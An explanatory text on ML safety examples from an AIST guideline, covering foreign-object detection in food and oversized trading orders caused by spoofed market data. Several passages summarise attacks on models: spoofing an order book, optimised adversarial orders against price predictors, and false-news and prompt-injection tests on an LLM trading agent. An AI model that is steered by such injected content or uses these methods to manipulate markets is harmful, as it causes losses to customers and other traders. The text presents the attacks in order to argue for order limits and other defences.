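A claim such as "99% detection" means little until the supplier says which objects it used. Engineers who test materials use a probability-of-detection curve, which relates the chance *P* of finding an object to a property such as its size *s*. One common form is

log(−log(1 − *P*)) = *c*₀ + *c*₁ · *s*

where testers choose *c*₀ and *c*₁ to fit a series of hits and misses. With invented values of −2 and 0.7 per millimetre, the detector finds 42% of pieces at 2 millimetres, 67% at 3, 89% at 4 and 99% at 5. A supplier that tests only 5-millimetre pieces can report 99%. If half the pieces are 2 millimetres instead, the same detector scores 71%.

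Engineers often summarise the curve by the size at which it reaches 90%. *Quantifying the effect of X-ray scattering for data generation* (Andriiashen, van Liere and colleagues, 2023) used such curves for simulated cavities in cylinders of plastic, aluminium and iron. The networks reliably found cavities larger than about 1.3 millimetres. A cylinder is much more regular than a chicken fillet, so this figure illustrates the method but is not an estimate for a food line.

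In food, the position of an object can matter as much as its size. For the 2024 study, Andriiashen and colleagues X-rayed chicken fillets at two energies and divided one absorption value by the other at each point. In meat alone, the thickness cancels out and this ratio stays constant. A bone changes the ratio by

Δ*R* = αβ(*R*_bone − *R*_meat) / (1 + αβ)

where α is the thickness of the bone divided by that of the meat, and β is how many times as strongly bone absorbs as meat. If β is 3, a 2-millimetre bone in 10 millimetres of meat produces 38% of the largest possible change. In 30 millimetres of meat it produces only 17%. In the experiment, the network consistently found bones of a given size in some places and missed them in others. The team therefore plotted detection against contrast, which predicts the result better but is less useful to a factory, because safety rules refer to the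 size of an object.

The network's training data came from 14 fillets and 44 rib fragments between 1.5 and 11 millimetres long, and the test used two small fragments moved around two other fillets. For a 90% chance of detection, a bone needed a contrast of about 0.09 with an exposure of 100 milliseconds and about 0.21 with 20 milliseconds. This increase is close to what is expected from physics, since a fifth of the exposure collects a fifth of the X-rays and makes the relative noise about 2.2 times as large. A faster belt shortens the exposure and therefore reduces safety, and better training can only partly make up for this.

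The test counted a bone as found if the network marked more than a tenth of its area. This lenient threshold is sensible for a line that rejects whole packs. *Unsupervised foreign object detection based on dual-energy absorptiometry in the food industry* (2021) likewise evaluates its method by how many contaminated samples it finds, rather than how exactly it outlines the objects. But the bone-detection network also flagged 4% of boneless images taken with the longest exposure, even though they came from the same set as its training data. At that rate, a line inspecting a million boneless packs would raise 40,000 false alarms.

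Materials differ too, and the order depends on the sensor. Xu and Lu report a study that put small pieces of foreign material on 12 chicken fillets and combined cameras for visible and infrared light:

| Piece | Detected |
|---|---|
| All opaque materials, 5 × 5 mm | 100% |
| Polymer, 2 × 2 mm | 95% |
| Wood, 2 × 2 mm | 95% |
| Metal, 2 × 2 mm | 81% |

Metal was the hardest material to detect here, although it is the easiest for an X-ray scanner. The perfect score for large pieces doesn't include transparent and semi-transparent plastic, which the researchers excluded because its spectrum was too hard to distinguish. All the pieces lay on the surface, so the results don't apply to pieces inside the meat.

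In *Parameter- and Compute-Efficient Spatial–Spectral Transformer Framework for Pixel-Level Classification*, Khan, Yoon and Bhandarkar (2026) put 5-millimetre pieces of 12 polymers, including transparent plastic, on 52 fillets. They recorded 171 bands of near-infrared light for each pixel and trained a model to identify the material. It classified 99.39% of 248,540 test pixels correctly. A factory could use this identification to trace the plastic's source, since polyurethane, for example, may come from a conveyor belt.

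That figure can't be converted into a miss rate per fillet. The team split the data by pixel, so pixels from the same piece of plastic could be in both the training and the test data. The model also used a 7 × 7 patch around each pixel, so neighbouring patches overlapped. The team left out pixels at the edges of objects, where the light mixes. Small errors also add up over a whole fillet. If the model mistakes 0.1% of the pixels in a clean 200,000-pixel fillet for plastic, that fillet has 200 false plastic pixels, and the factory needs a further rule for deciding which clusters to reject.

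Speed is another obstacle. The model processed about 213,000 patches a second, so one full image of 638 by 1,068 pixels would take around 3.2 seconds. Poultry lines can run at 140 to 250 birds a minute, which leaves less than half a second per bird. The software would have to skip the belt around the meat, use fewer pixels or run on several processors.

### Learning from few contaminated samples

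By the 3/*n* rule, a factory must test 300 contaminated packs without a miss to support a claim of 99% detection for just one material and size. Four materials in three sizes would need 3,600. If one pack in 100,000 is contaminated, the factory would have to inspect about 30 million packs to encounter 300 contaminated ones, so factories test with objects they have put into packs themselves. For training, developers mainly get round the shortage by using only normal product or by making images of contaminated product.

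#### Training on normal product

A model trained only on good product learns how that product normally looks and rejects anything that differs too much, like the autoencoder in the SMIRK braking system. Kewpie, a Japanese maker of mayonnaise and baby food, chose this approach for diced potatoes after first considering a sorter trained on both good and bad ones, because it couldn't collect enough bad ones. Ogino (2017), in *How AI can help make safer baby food (and other products)*, describes the project from inside the company's production division. Kewpie inspected four to five tons of ingredients a day by eye, and older camera systems needed separate rules for each of the 400 or more ingredients at its Tosu plant. The developers used over 18,000 photographs from the line.

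Kewpie tested a prototype at the plant in April 2017. Ogino reports "near-perfect accuracy" but gives no miss rate, false alarm rate or number of defective pieces. The account appeared on the blog of Google, whose software Kewpie had used. The account is good evidence that a factory found the method practical, but it doesn't show how safe the method was. The prototype looked for defective potato, which is a different problem from finding a piece of clear plastic on a potato cube. Kewpie kept its staff on the line to inspect the potatoes after the machine had removed most of the bad pieces.

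A detector trained only on normal product still has to be tested on contaminated samples, because otherwise nobody can tell how many objects a given threshold would miss. Such detectors are usually summarized by the area under the curve, which can be high even when there are many false alarms. Xu and Lu cite a model for strawberries and blueberries with an area under the curve of 0.923, which means that a randomly chosen defective item looks more abnormal than a randomly chosen good one 92.3% of the time. On average, the other 7.7% of good items look more abnormal than a defective one, which is about 77,000 in a million good packs.

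#### Making contaminated images

Simulation can supply images that a factory would take years to collect. Andriiashen and colleagues started with clear X-ray images of real bones in chicken, taken with a one-second exposure, and added the noise that a shorter exposure would cause. They trained networks on these generated images and tested them on generated and real ones. At 100 milliseconds, the contrast needed for 90% detection was 0.10 on generated images and 0.09 on real ones. At 20 milliseconds it was 0.18 and 0.21, a difference within the margin of error. At 50 milliseconds it was 0.13 and 0.14, but the uncertainty in the second figure was 0.17, so that comparison shows very little.

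This method gives developers more noise conditions but no new bones, because every generated image comes from one of the original fragments. Fully simulated objects can have any shape, but the simulation must get the physics right. In the cylinder study, Andriiashen and colleagues trained networks on data simulated with and without X-ray scattering, which takes a lot of computing to simulate. Leaving out scattering usually changed the size of the smallest detectable cavity by less than 5%, but the change reached 15%, or about 0.4 millimetres, where scattering was strong. The error was greatest for the smallest defects, which developers most need help with.

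#### AIST's trial on metal parts

AIST had the same shortage when it tried its own checks on photographs of metal products. The magnetic tiles in the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline, 2nd revision Annex 2* (2021) had five types of defect, and fraying was the rarest. The report lists 64 frayed images and 1,904 normal ones, but its later tables have half as many, 32 and 952. The larger numbers probably include a second image for each photograph that marks the defect.

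The team enlarged the collection by rotating each photograph, flipping it in two directions and changing its brightness. This turned 32 images of frayed tiles into 160 but added no new frays, and some of the original photographs already showed the same object in different light. The 4,704 training images are exactly 70% of the enlarged set, so the team seems to have made the variants before separating the training and test data. If so, a test image could be a mirror image of a training image. Xu and Lu likewise criticise a study of foreign objects in tea for enlarging 836 images to 9,196 before dividing them. Even after the enlargement, AIST's training data contained no brightly lit frayed tiles, while the test data contained four.

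In an earlier trial on the original photographs, AIST aimed for a recall and precision of at least 70% for every type of defect. The model found only 50% of the frayed tiles when trained on half of the photographs, but when trained on 70% of them, it found all the frayed tiles and at least 80% of every other type. The published percentages imply that the test included only five frayed tiles, and finding all five is compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%. They also imply that the model passed about 12 of 82 defective tiles, or 15%, as free of defects. AIST's target doesn't separate out these misses, because it counts mistaking a crack for a break the same as mistaking a crack for a good tile, although only the second mistake sends a defective tile to a customer.

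A later trial on metal castings had plenty of defects, but its results are still hard to interpret for safety. AIST treated missed defects as a safety problem, because shipping bad parts harms the business, and false rejections as a performance problem. It reported only a single test accuracy of 97.90%, or 15 errors in 715 images. The model could have passed anywhere from none of the defective castings, if all 15 errors were false rejections, to 3.3% of them, if all were misses. AIST also put small internal holes outside the system's scope because a camera can hardly detect them, so castings with such holes still reach customers unless another inspection finds them.

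### A million packs

Suppose one pack in 100,000 is contaminated, and a detector finds 99% of the contaminated packs and rejects 0.5% of the clean ones. In a million packs, the average result is:

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Clean | About 5,000 | About 995,000 |

The detector misses about one contaminated pack in every ten million packs it inspects, which is very good. But only about 0.2% of the rejected packs are contaminated. In general, with a contamination rate π, a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*, the contaminated share of the rejects is

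π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

When contamination is rare, the share of rejects that are contaminated depends mostly on how the contamination rate π compares with the false alarm rate *f*. Raising detection from 99% to 100% hardly changes this share. For half of the rejects to be contaminated, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 200 to about one in 100,000.

The same formula explains why a trial can look much better than normal production. Xu and Lu report a test of package seals, run during a period of production problems, that caught 206 faulty packs, missed 3, rejected 13 good packs and passed 4,082. About 94% of the rejects were faulty. If the same detection and false alarm rates applied on a line where one pack in 100,000 was faulty, only about 0.3% of the rejects would be faulty. The miss rate also depends on the denominator. The three missed packs were 0.07% of all packs,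 the figure the original study quoted, but 1.4% of the faulty ones.

If a good pack costs 200 yen, as in the earlier food inspector example, throwing away all the rejects costs about a million yen for every million packs, or roughly 100,000 yen for each contaminated pack removed. A factory can raise the threshold to waste less, or have someone check the rejects and save the good ones.

### What happens to the human re-check

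Only about one in 500 of the rejects in this example is contaminated, and people often miss things that are rarely present. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) measured this effect by having people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

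A worker who misses 30% of the contaminated packs among the rejects puts about three of them back on sale. The line then releases about three contaminated packs per million instead of 0.1, so the re-check makes the line thirty times as dangerous. If each miss costs a million yen, as in the earlier example, the re-check saves a million yen of good food and causes about three million yen of harm, not counting the worker's wages.

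A food worker may do better than the people in the experiment, because the software can mark where it found something and the worker can open the pack. But a bone fragment inside a fillet may not be visible, while a tool in a picture is. Xu and Lu report only one comparison with human inspectors, and it isn't encouraging. An imaging system found 73% of the parasitic worms in cod and manual inspection found about 50%, though the two didn't necessarily inspect the same fish.

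Later experiments in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) suggest a partial remedy. People who rarely found a target became more willing to answer that nothing was there, but no worse at telling targets from other objects. Short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback made them more careful for a while. A factory could do something similar by mixing marked test packs into the rejects, which would also let it measure how many its workers miss.

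Sending the rejects through a second detector with a different sensor may be better. If this detector is as good as the first and its errors are independent, about 10 contaminated and 25 clean packs out of some 5,000 remain rejected. The factory can throw all 35 away for about 7,000 yen, and the two detectors together miss about 0.2 contaminated packs per million. A second X-ray scanner would help much less, because the same folds of meat would probably cause errors in both.

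Contamination is even rarer among the packs the detector accepts, at one in ten million. A worker who re-checks one of these packs every second for eight hours a day would encounter a contaminated one about every 350 working days. At that rate, AIST's lower safety level for lines where a worker re-checks every pack is hard to justify, although the check could still be useful for materials the detector can't find at all.

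### Hazard control, size limits and recalls

Food makers manage hazards like these through hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), a method that the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations' food standards body, sets out for companies worldwide. A team lists the hazards in a process and identifies the critical control points, the steps where control is essential. For each point, the team sets a measurable limit, monitors whether the process stays within it, and decides in advance what to do if it doesn't. The team also keeps records and verifies that the plan works.

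The last detector on a line is often a critical control point. Workers can't directly confirm that every pack is free of glass, so they regularly send test pieces of a known material and size down the line. If the detector fails to reject one, the factory holds everything it has packed since the last successful check. With hourly checks and 100 packs a minute, that could be 6,000 packs.

This routine suits a metal detector better than a trained model. Rejecting a plastic card with a steel ball in it shows that the sensor and pusher arm work, but a model that easily recognises the card may still miss a chip of bone in a thick fillet. A more useful test would put different objects in different places in real product. Xu and Lu also want factories to examine samples of accepted packs, because checking only rejects cannot reveal the objects that were missed. They would have factories validate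 their controls again after any change to the model or threshold.

Xu and Lu disagree with setting a safety threshold by cost alone, which is what the formula for choosing a decision threshold does. They would use such a formula for quality grading, where the worst outcome is a bruised apple in the wrong box. For hazards, they would first set limits that the process must meet and then reduce waste within them. A fixed limit stops a company from justifying a dangerous threshold by putting a low price on injuries. But no detector finds everything, so whoever sets the limit still has to decide how many misses to tolerate.

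Official size limits help in judging whether a detector is good enough. The US Food and Drug Administration's policy on hard or sharp foreign objects treats ready-to-eat food as adulterated if it contains one between 7 and 25 millimetres long. Smaller objects rarely injure healthy adults, but they can count as a hazard in food for infants, surgery patients or older people. The US Department of Agriculture, which oversees meat and poultry, has no general size threshold for foreign materials, as Khan and colleagues note. A detector that finds 99% of 5-millimetre pieces and 42% of 2-millimetre ones might therefore be good enough for adult ready meals, but it would be a poor choice for baby food.

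A contaminated pack that reaches customers can cost the maker far more than the pack is worth. In September 2025, Hillshire Brands, a subsidiary of the American meat company Tyson Foods, recalled about 58 million pounds (26,000 tonnes) of corn dogs and sausages on sticks because some had pieces of wood in the batter. The company had received complaints from customers, five of whom reported injuries. X-ray scanners have difficulty detecting wood, and in these products a detector would also have to distinguish stray pieces from the wooden stick.

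The recall covered about six months of production, although probably only a small share of the products contained loose wood. Once customers find foreign objects, a maker has to recall everything it can't show to be safe. Regular checks with realistic test pieces can narrow a recall to the packs made after the last successful check, but only for materials that the detector can find.

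## Oversized orders caused by manipulated market data

AIST's third example of a safety failure, from automated securities trading, is "an order exceeding the acceptable level" that results from "illegal input such as spoofing". A manipulator places orders that they intend to cancel, and the victim's ML component treats them as real supply or demand. The harmful output is the victim's resulting order, which is larger than the victim has decided to allow.

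AIST's Japanese fourth edition calls the manipulation 見せ玉 (*misegyoku*), roughly "orders for show". AIST translates 不正 (*fusei*) as "illegal", but the word can also mean "improper", and Japanese programmers use it for any invalid input. On that reading, the example would also cover a faulty price feed, even if nobody broke the law.

AIST also uses trading to illustrate performance. A component that predicts share prices should keep its errors small and produce a high total return from its trades. Neither measure limits the size of a single order, so order size needs a separate requirement.

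### How spoofing distorts an order book

An order book is an exchange's list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. It consists of limit orders, each of which gives a number of shares and the worst price the trader will accept. An offer to buy is a bid, and an offer to sell is an ask. When the highest bid reaches the lowest ask, the exchange matches the two and removes them from the book. The others can stay there for a long time, and other traders can see them. A very small book might look like this:

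| Price | Bids (shares) | Asks (shares) |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | | 300 |
| 101 | | 200 |
| 100 | 200 | |
| 99 | 300 | |

A manipulator who has shares to sell can add a bid for 2,000 shares at 99. Other traders may conclude that demand is strong and the price is about to rise, and some of them will pay more for the manipulator's shares. The manipulator then cancels the bid.

The exchange's data are accurate throughout, because the bid was in the book and someone could have accepted it. A firm that checks its data feed against the exchange's records will therefore find no errors, although the same check would expose a faulty feed.

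### What the law prohibits

The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans spoofing, which it defines as placing an order while planning to cancel it before anyone accepts it (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020). The same paper describes layering, a similar practice in which a trader places many orders on one side of the book. The Dodd-Frank ban covers futures and related contracts. For shares, which are closer to AIST's example, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) relies on older, more general bans on manipulation and fraud.

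Japan's Financial Instruments and Exchange Act prohibits orders that mislead others about trading activity or move the price, if the trader's purpose is to induce others to trade. Offenders can go to prison for up to ten years, and regulators can impose administrative fines. In 2024, they fined Nomura Securities about 22 million yen for manipulating the Japanese government bond futures market.

Under both countries' laws, whether an order is illegal depends on the trader's purpose. Traders on electronic exchanges cancel most of their orders, usually because prices have moved, so a cancellation alone is weak evidence of manipulation. An investigator can examine a trader's messages and months of trading, but the victim's model has to respond to the current order book.

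In slides titled *Spoofing and Manipulating*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) argue that trading algorithms can unintentionally learn to manipulate an order book when individually harmless actions occur in a particular sequence. They consider conditions on the Nasdaq exchange that make this more likely. Without intent, such orders might not meet a legal definition of spoofing, but they could mislead another firm's model just as much.

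### A model that trades on imbalance

Suppose a model measures the imbalance of the book as

(bids − asks) / (bids + asks)

and orders 1,500 shares times the result. Its owner never wants it to buy more than 400 shares. The table shows what it does in four situations.

| Situation | Bids | Asks | Imbalance | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false bid | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| False bid of 364 | 864 | 500 | 0.27 | 400 |
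| False bid of 2,000 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.67 | 1,000 |
| False bid of 2,000 in a book ten times as deep | 7,000 | 5,000 | 0.17 | 250 |

The model orders two and a half times its limit when it receives the false bid of 2,000. A genuine bid of 2,000 would have the same effect, so the fault would remain even if nobody manipulated the market.

The order can also make the next one larger. Only 500 shares are for sale, so the model buys them all and bids for the other 500. If the manipulator then cancels, the book contains bids for 1,000 shares and no asks. The imbalance is 1, and the model orders another 1,500 shares unless new sellers arrive first or its developers have made it ignore its own bids.

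The simplest external check caps every order at 400 shares. This prevents the order for 1,000, but a model that runs once a second can still order 1,200 shares in three seconds by placing three orders for 400. The owner therefore also needs a cumulative limit, such as one on the shares the model holds plus those it has ordered.

Even a cumulative limit on holdings misses some losses. If the model buys 400 shares at 101 and then sells them at 99, it loses 800 and holds nothing, so it can repeat the trades. Fifty such rounds would cost 40,000 without breaking the limit. A limit on total losses or on the total number of shares traded would catch this pattern.

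The developers can also make the model itself less sensitive. If it uses the average imbalance over the past minute, a false bid that lasts two seconds raises the average by only 0.02, and the model orders about 33 shares. The manipulator would have to leave the bid in the book for longer, which would increase the risk that someone accepts it. But the model would also respond more slowly to genuine demand, so the developers would trade some performance for safety. They could instead multiply the imbalance by 400, which would keep each individual order within the limit but shrink the useful ones too.

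### Simulated markets with a spoofer

Researchers can't easily measure spoofing in real markets because they don't know which orders were false. Wang and Wellman therefore built a simulated market in 2017, and *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) developed it further. In this market, 28 or 65 ordinary traders trade a single security over 10,000 time steps. Some use only their own estimate of the security's value. A spoofer can mislead the others because they also learn from recent orders which prices other traders are likely to accept.

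Wang and colleagues first let traders choose between strategies that learn from the order book and strategies that ignore it, with no spoofer present. They varied how much the security's value moved and how well traders could observe it, which gave nine environments for each of two market sizes. In 16 of the 18 cases, some traders chose to learn from the order book, and markets generally worked better when traders could do so. Ignoring the book would protect a trader from spoofing, but would usually mean losing the benefits of learning from it.

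The spoofer then kept a bid for 200 units in the book, just below the best genuine bid. Without spoofing, each side of the book held only about 12 units in the smaller market and 30 in the larger one. The false bid raised prices and had these average effects on the traders' total gains:

| | 28 traders | 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Traders who learn from the book | −184 | −238 |
| Traders who ignore it | +19 | +40 |
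| Greatest possible gain for all traders together | 18,389 | 43,526 |

The misled traders lost about 1% of the greatest possible gain in the smaller market and about 0.5% in the larger one. When traders could change strategy in response, fewer learned from the order book, but some still did, so the market could still be manipulated.

These losses are small partly because the simulation prevents the oversized orders in AIST's example. Each trader orders one unit at a time and can never hold more than ten, limits that act like the cap and the cumulative limit in the earlier example. A misled trader therefore only pays the wrong price. The simulation exaggerates the danger in another respect, because the spoofer can cancel the false bid instantly and nobody can ever accept it.

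Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) simulated spoofing in markets with different levels of liquidity, meaning how easily people can trade without moving the price. Spoofing was much less profitable in the more liquid markets and did less harm to other traders. This agrees with the last row of the imbalance table, where the same false bid in a deeper book leads to an order within the limit. A firm could therefore set lower limits for thinly traded shares.

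Wang and colleagues also propose defences that work without identifying spoofers. An exchange could hide the best few prices on each side of the book, which makes it harder for a spoofer to place a false order safely. Traders could ignore the price levels where false orders are most likely, or correct their own prices for the expected distortion. Wang and colleagues judge these changes to trading strategies by how well they resist manipulation and how well they perform in an honest market. A firm should also test its own model both ways, because a model that ignores all market data would be immune to spoofing but could still trade poorly.

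### Attacks on price-prediction models

A false bid for 2,000 shares misleads people as well as models. Some learned models also react strongly to changes that a person would hardly notice, as Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*. They trained models on Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. Each model used 60 seconds of data to predict whether a price measure based on the book would rise, fall or stay about the same ten seconds later. They used an optimisation method to find small additional orders that would make a prediction wrong.

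The results for Ford, with chance at about 33%, were:

| Model | Normal accuracy | With random orders | With optimised orders | Average value of the optimised orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 |
| Simple neural network | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| Recurrent neural network | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | $10,340 |

The random orders had a budget of more than $2 million and did little damage. The optimised orders for the simple neural network were only 0.4% of the shares in the book. In the imbalance example, a false bid of that size would be four shares, and the model would order about six. The weakness that Goldblum and colleagues found is therefore a lack of stability, in AIST's terms, rather than a reasonable response to misleading information. The neural networks were generally a little more accurate than the linear models, so a team that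 compared only accuracy under normal conditions would probably have chosen one of them.

These attacks are unrealistic because the attacker needs to know the model and the next minute of trading. In a second test without either advantage, the researchers calculated one fixed pattern of orders on one model and applied it to new data and other models. A pattern calculated on the simple network switched 40% of the recurrent network's correct predictions for Ford to the answer they wanted, with orders that made up about 0.8% of the order book. Keeping a model secret therefore gives limited protection, although the same pattern worked on only 12% of the linear model's predictions.

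Nvidia was much harder to attack, which the researchers attribute to its share price of about $180, against $9 for Ford. An attacker can add only whole shares, so a higher price makes each step more expensive and the attack harder to fine-tune. Nvidia also traded about a fifth as much as Ford, but this need not contradict the finding that liquidity protects a market, because the two experiments measured different things. Gu and colleagues studied whether spoofing is profitable and how much it harms other traders, while Goldblum and colleagues studied how finely an attacker can adjust one model's input.

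Even the more realistic test provides little evidence about losses. It used recorded data, so other traders could not react to the false orders. Its models were deliberately simple and only made predictions. A wrong prediction leads to an oversized order only if the software that converts predictions into orders allows it.

### Trading agents that read the news

Newer trading systems give market data and news to a large language model and let it decide whether to buy, sell or hold. Some American brokers now let customers connect such agents to their accounts. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested how easily false news changes an agent's decisions. They left out spoofing, but AIST's wording covers both kinds of manipulated input.

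Their agent followed price trends in 15 American shares and used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. They first recorded its decision for each share, then added a false item to its input and counted how often the action or the number of shares changed. In about 10,000 decisions, including variations on the main tests, they found:

- False information changed 62% of decisions. Prompt injection, where the added text tries to give the model new instructions, changed only 14%.
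- Two short reports, of a chief executive's arrest and a finance chief's resignation, changed the decision for all 15 shares every time.
- For reports of this kind, removing signs of credibility such as a named source could cut the success rate from 100% to zero, although the claim stayed the same.
- Invented technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it was about to buy.

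Random variation can't explain these changes, since the agent made the same decision in all 150 control runs without false news. The low figure for prompt injection could reassure a firm that tests only for prompt injection. The agent resisted new instructions fairly well, but its original instructions included acting on news.

A stronger model didn't solve the problem. False reports of specific events still worked 93% of the time on GPT-4o, and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, was no better. The attacks still succeeded 74% of the time when several agents debated, but only 9% of the time when one agent combined the others' reports. Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 academic trading schemes and found none that both verified the source of a news item and checked the item against other outlets.

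Of the successful false-news attacks, 95% changed the action the agent took and 5% changed only the number of shares it traded. A typical false item made the agent commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power.

Wang and Saxena suggest a cap on how much a single decision can change a position. This would limit the loss from false news, though it wouldn't stop the news from misleading the agent. If the share price fell by 10% after the trade, the agent would lose $1,600 without a cap and $200 with a $2,000 cap.

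The cap protects the customer better than it protects the market. If 10,000 customers use similar agents and the agents all read the same false report, they could place $20 million of orders in the same direction without any of them exceeding the cap. No single firm's limit can prevent a market movement like the one in 2013, when hackers posted a false report of explosions at the White House from the Associated Press's Twitter account and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes.

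### Pre-trade controls

Conventional software can check each order after a model has chosen it and before the exchange receives it. Financial regulators call these checks pre-trade controls. They are external checks in AIST's sense, and they don't rely on detecting false data behind an order.

In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires risk controls at brokers that have access to an exchange or provide it to customers. The broker must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. It must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others. The broker may judge price and size order by order or over a short period. With some exceptions, the controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so it can't rely only on a customer's software.

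The European Union's equivalent is a set of technical standards known as RTS 6, which has applied since 2018 to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Its main controls would have these effects on the model that trades on imbalance:

| Control | What it does | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order volume | Blocks an order for too many shares | Stops the order for 1,000 |
| Maximum order value | Blocks an order worth too much | Stops it if the limit is below about 100,000 |
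| Price collar | Blocks orders too far from a reference price | Limits how much the model can overpay |
| Message limit | Restricts the number of orders, changes and cancellations | Slows a series of small orders |
| Execution throttle | Disables a strategy after a set number of repetitions until a person re-enables it | Ends a series of small orders |
| Kill function | Cancels all orders that nobody has yet accepted | Stops further purchases but can't reverse earlier ones |

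Neither rule sets the actual limits, which depend on the firm and its customers. The agents that Wang and Saxena tested could place a $16,000 order from a $20,000 account without exceeding the customer's funds, and no broker would think the order unusually large. To block it, the customer would need a stricter limit of their own.

The check also must not rely on the manipulated data. Suppose a price collar blocks purchases more than 5% above the current midpoint between the best bid and the best ask. If false orders push the midpoint from 100 to 110, the collar's limit rises from 105 to 115.5, and the model can buy at 112. A collar based on an earlier price or another exchange's price would be harder to manipulate, but it might block legitimate trades when the price really has changed.

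RTS 6 also requires real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds of the event. A model that sends 100 orders a second could send 500 before an alert arrives.

### Two failures of conventional checks

The losses at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 show how such checks can fail. Knight's began with a faulty software installation and Citigroup's with a typing mistake. Neither loss came from an ML error, but the controls would have had to stop similar orders if a model had produced them.

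Knight was one of the largest traders of American shares. On 1 August 2012, it introduced new software for sending orders to exchanges, but a technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once activated an old function, which the eighth server still contained. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that signalled to the function that an order was complete, so the server sent orders without stopping.

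In about 45 minutes, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades involving 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million, and another trading firm took it over the following year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under Rule 15c3-5.

Knight's loss is a real case of losing money through a series of small orders, as in the imbalance example. Most of the trades were small, averaging roughly 100 shares, so a cap on single orders would have done little. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. It also didn't compare the orders leaving the system with those that had entered.

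Knight's staff had a chance to intervene but made the problem worse. An automated system sent them 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too. AIST's tables give a lower safety level for economic loss when people can avert it, but Knight's staff would have had to understand the fault before they could avert the loss.

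On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a group of shares worth $58 million, but entered the figure in the wrong field and created an order worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that began to sell it in pieces, and the trader cancelled the order after $1.4 billion of sales. These sales briefly pushed down share prices in several European countries and cost Citigroup about $48 million. British regulators fined the bank about £62 million in 2024.

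The largest total that a size limit lets through matters more than the share of bad orders it blocks. Here the controls blocked 57% of the order by value, which would be respectable for many detectors, but the part they allowed through was still more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

The trader had received 711 warnings in one pop-up window that showed only the first 18, and could dismiss them all without scrolling down. No hard limit rejected the whole order. A person had technically checked the order, but the check was too weak to rely on. A company that has traders approve a model's orders could test the traders with oversized orders that cannot reach the exchange.

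After the crash in European shares, the European Securities and Markets Authority asked a sample of firms how they used pre-trade controls. In January 2024, it began reviewing these controls with national regulators. The RTS 6 requirements were already in force in 2022, which suggests that the problem was more how firms applied such controls than a lack of rules.

### Safety or AI security

An oversized order is a safety matter if we classify failures by their result. The component has exceeded the firm's maximum, and the loss is the same whether the cause was a spoofer, a genuine large bid or a faulty feed. A safety engineer can write one requirement that covers all three causes, such as "never hold more than 400 shares", and test it without deciding what the bidder intended.

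An oversized order caused by manipulated market data is a matter of AI security if we classify failures by their cause. The fourth edition's definition of AI security explicitly includes malicious inputs that make a trained model malfunction. Wang, Hoang and colleagues likewise treat spoofing as an attack on a learned model, where the attacker can change the model's input only by placing and cancelling orders.

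The cause matters because an attacker chooses when the failure happens, as with the stickers on the stop sign. Suppose that only one minute in 100,000 naturally produces an order book that makes the model order too much. With 390 trading minutes a day, that is about once a year. If a manipulator learns to create such a book at a profit, it could happen several times a day. The firm could not have predicted that frequency from its historical data, which would show only how often the failure happens by accident.

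If a firm leaves the problem entirely to its security team, the team might put most of its effort into detecting spoofers, even though a false order looks like a genuine one until the trader cancels it. The team would also have no reason to prepare for a genuine bid that has the same effect as a false one.

AIST's security process allows for a limit on orders. Developers identify possible attackers and the points where they could influence the system, then look for four kinds of weakness: failing to check whether sources are trustworthy, to prevent attacks, to detect them, and to limit the damage. Checking sources helps against false news but does little against spoofing, since the exchange's data are accurate. Order limits are a way to limit the damage, and they work even when the other three defences fail.

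*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), a review of 15 academic trading schemes, argues that nobody can assess a trading agent's robustness and security separately, because an attacker can deliberately cause the market shock that the agent handles badly. The safety requirement should set the largest acceptable order and loss, and security analysts should assume that someone will try to make the model exceed them.

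### Whether losing money is a safety matter

In ordinary English, and in most functional safety standards, a trading loss is not a safety matter. Nobody is injured, investors accept the possibility of losses, and money, unlike a life, can usually be replaced. Using the word "safety" for both financial loss and injury could also mislead the public. A firm might advertise a "safe" trading model when it means only that the model keeps to its order limits, and customers might think they can't lose their savings.

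The argument for AIST's broader use is that the same methods work in trading. A trading firm can list the ways its model could cause a serious loss, set a tolerable limit, and put independent software between the model and the exchange, much as a machine builder puts a brake on a blade. Severe losses can also harm people, because if a firm fails, its employees lose their jobs and its customers may lose money they need for rent or medical treatment.

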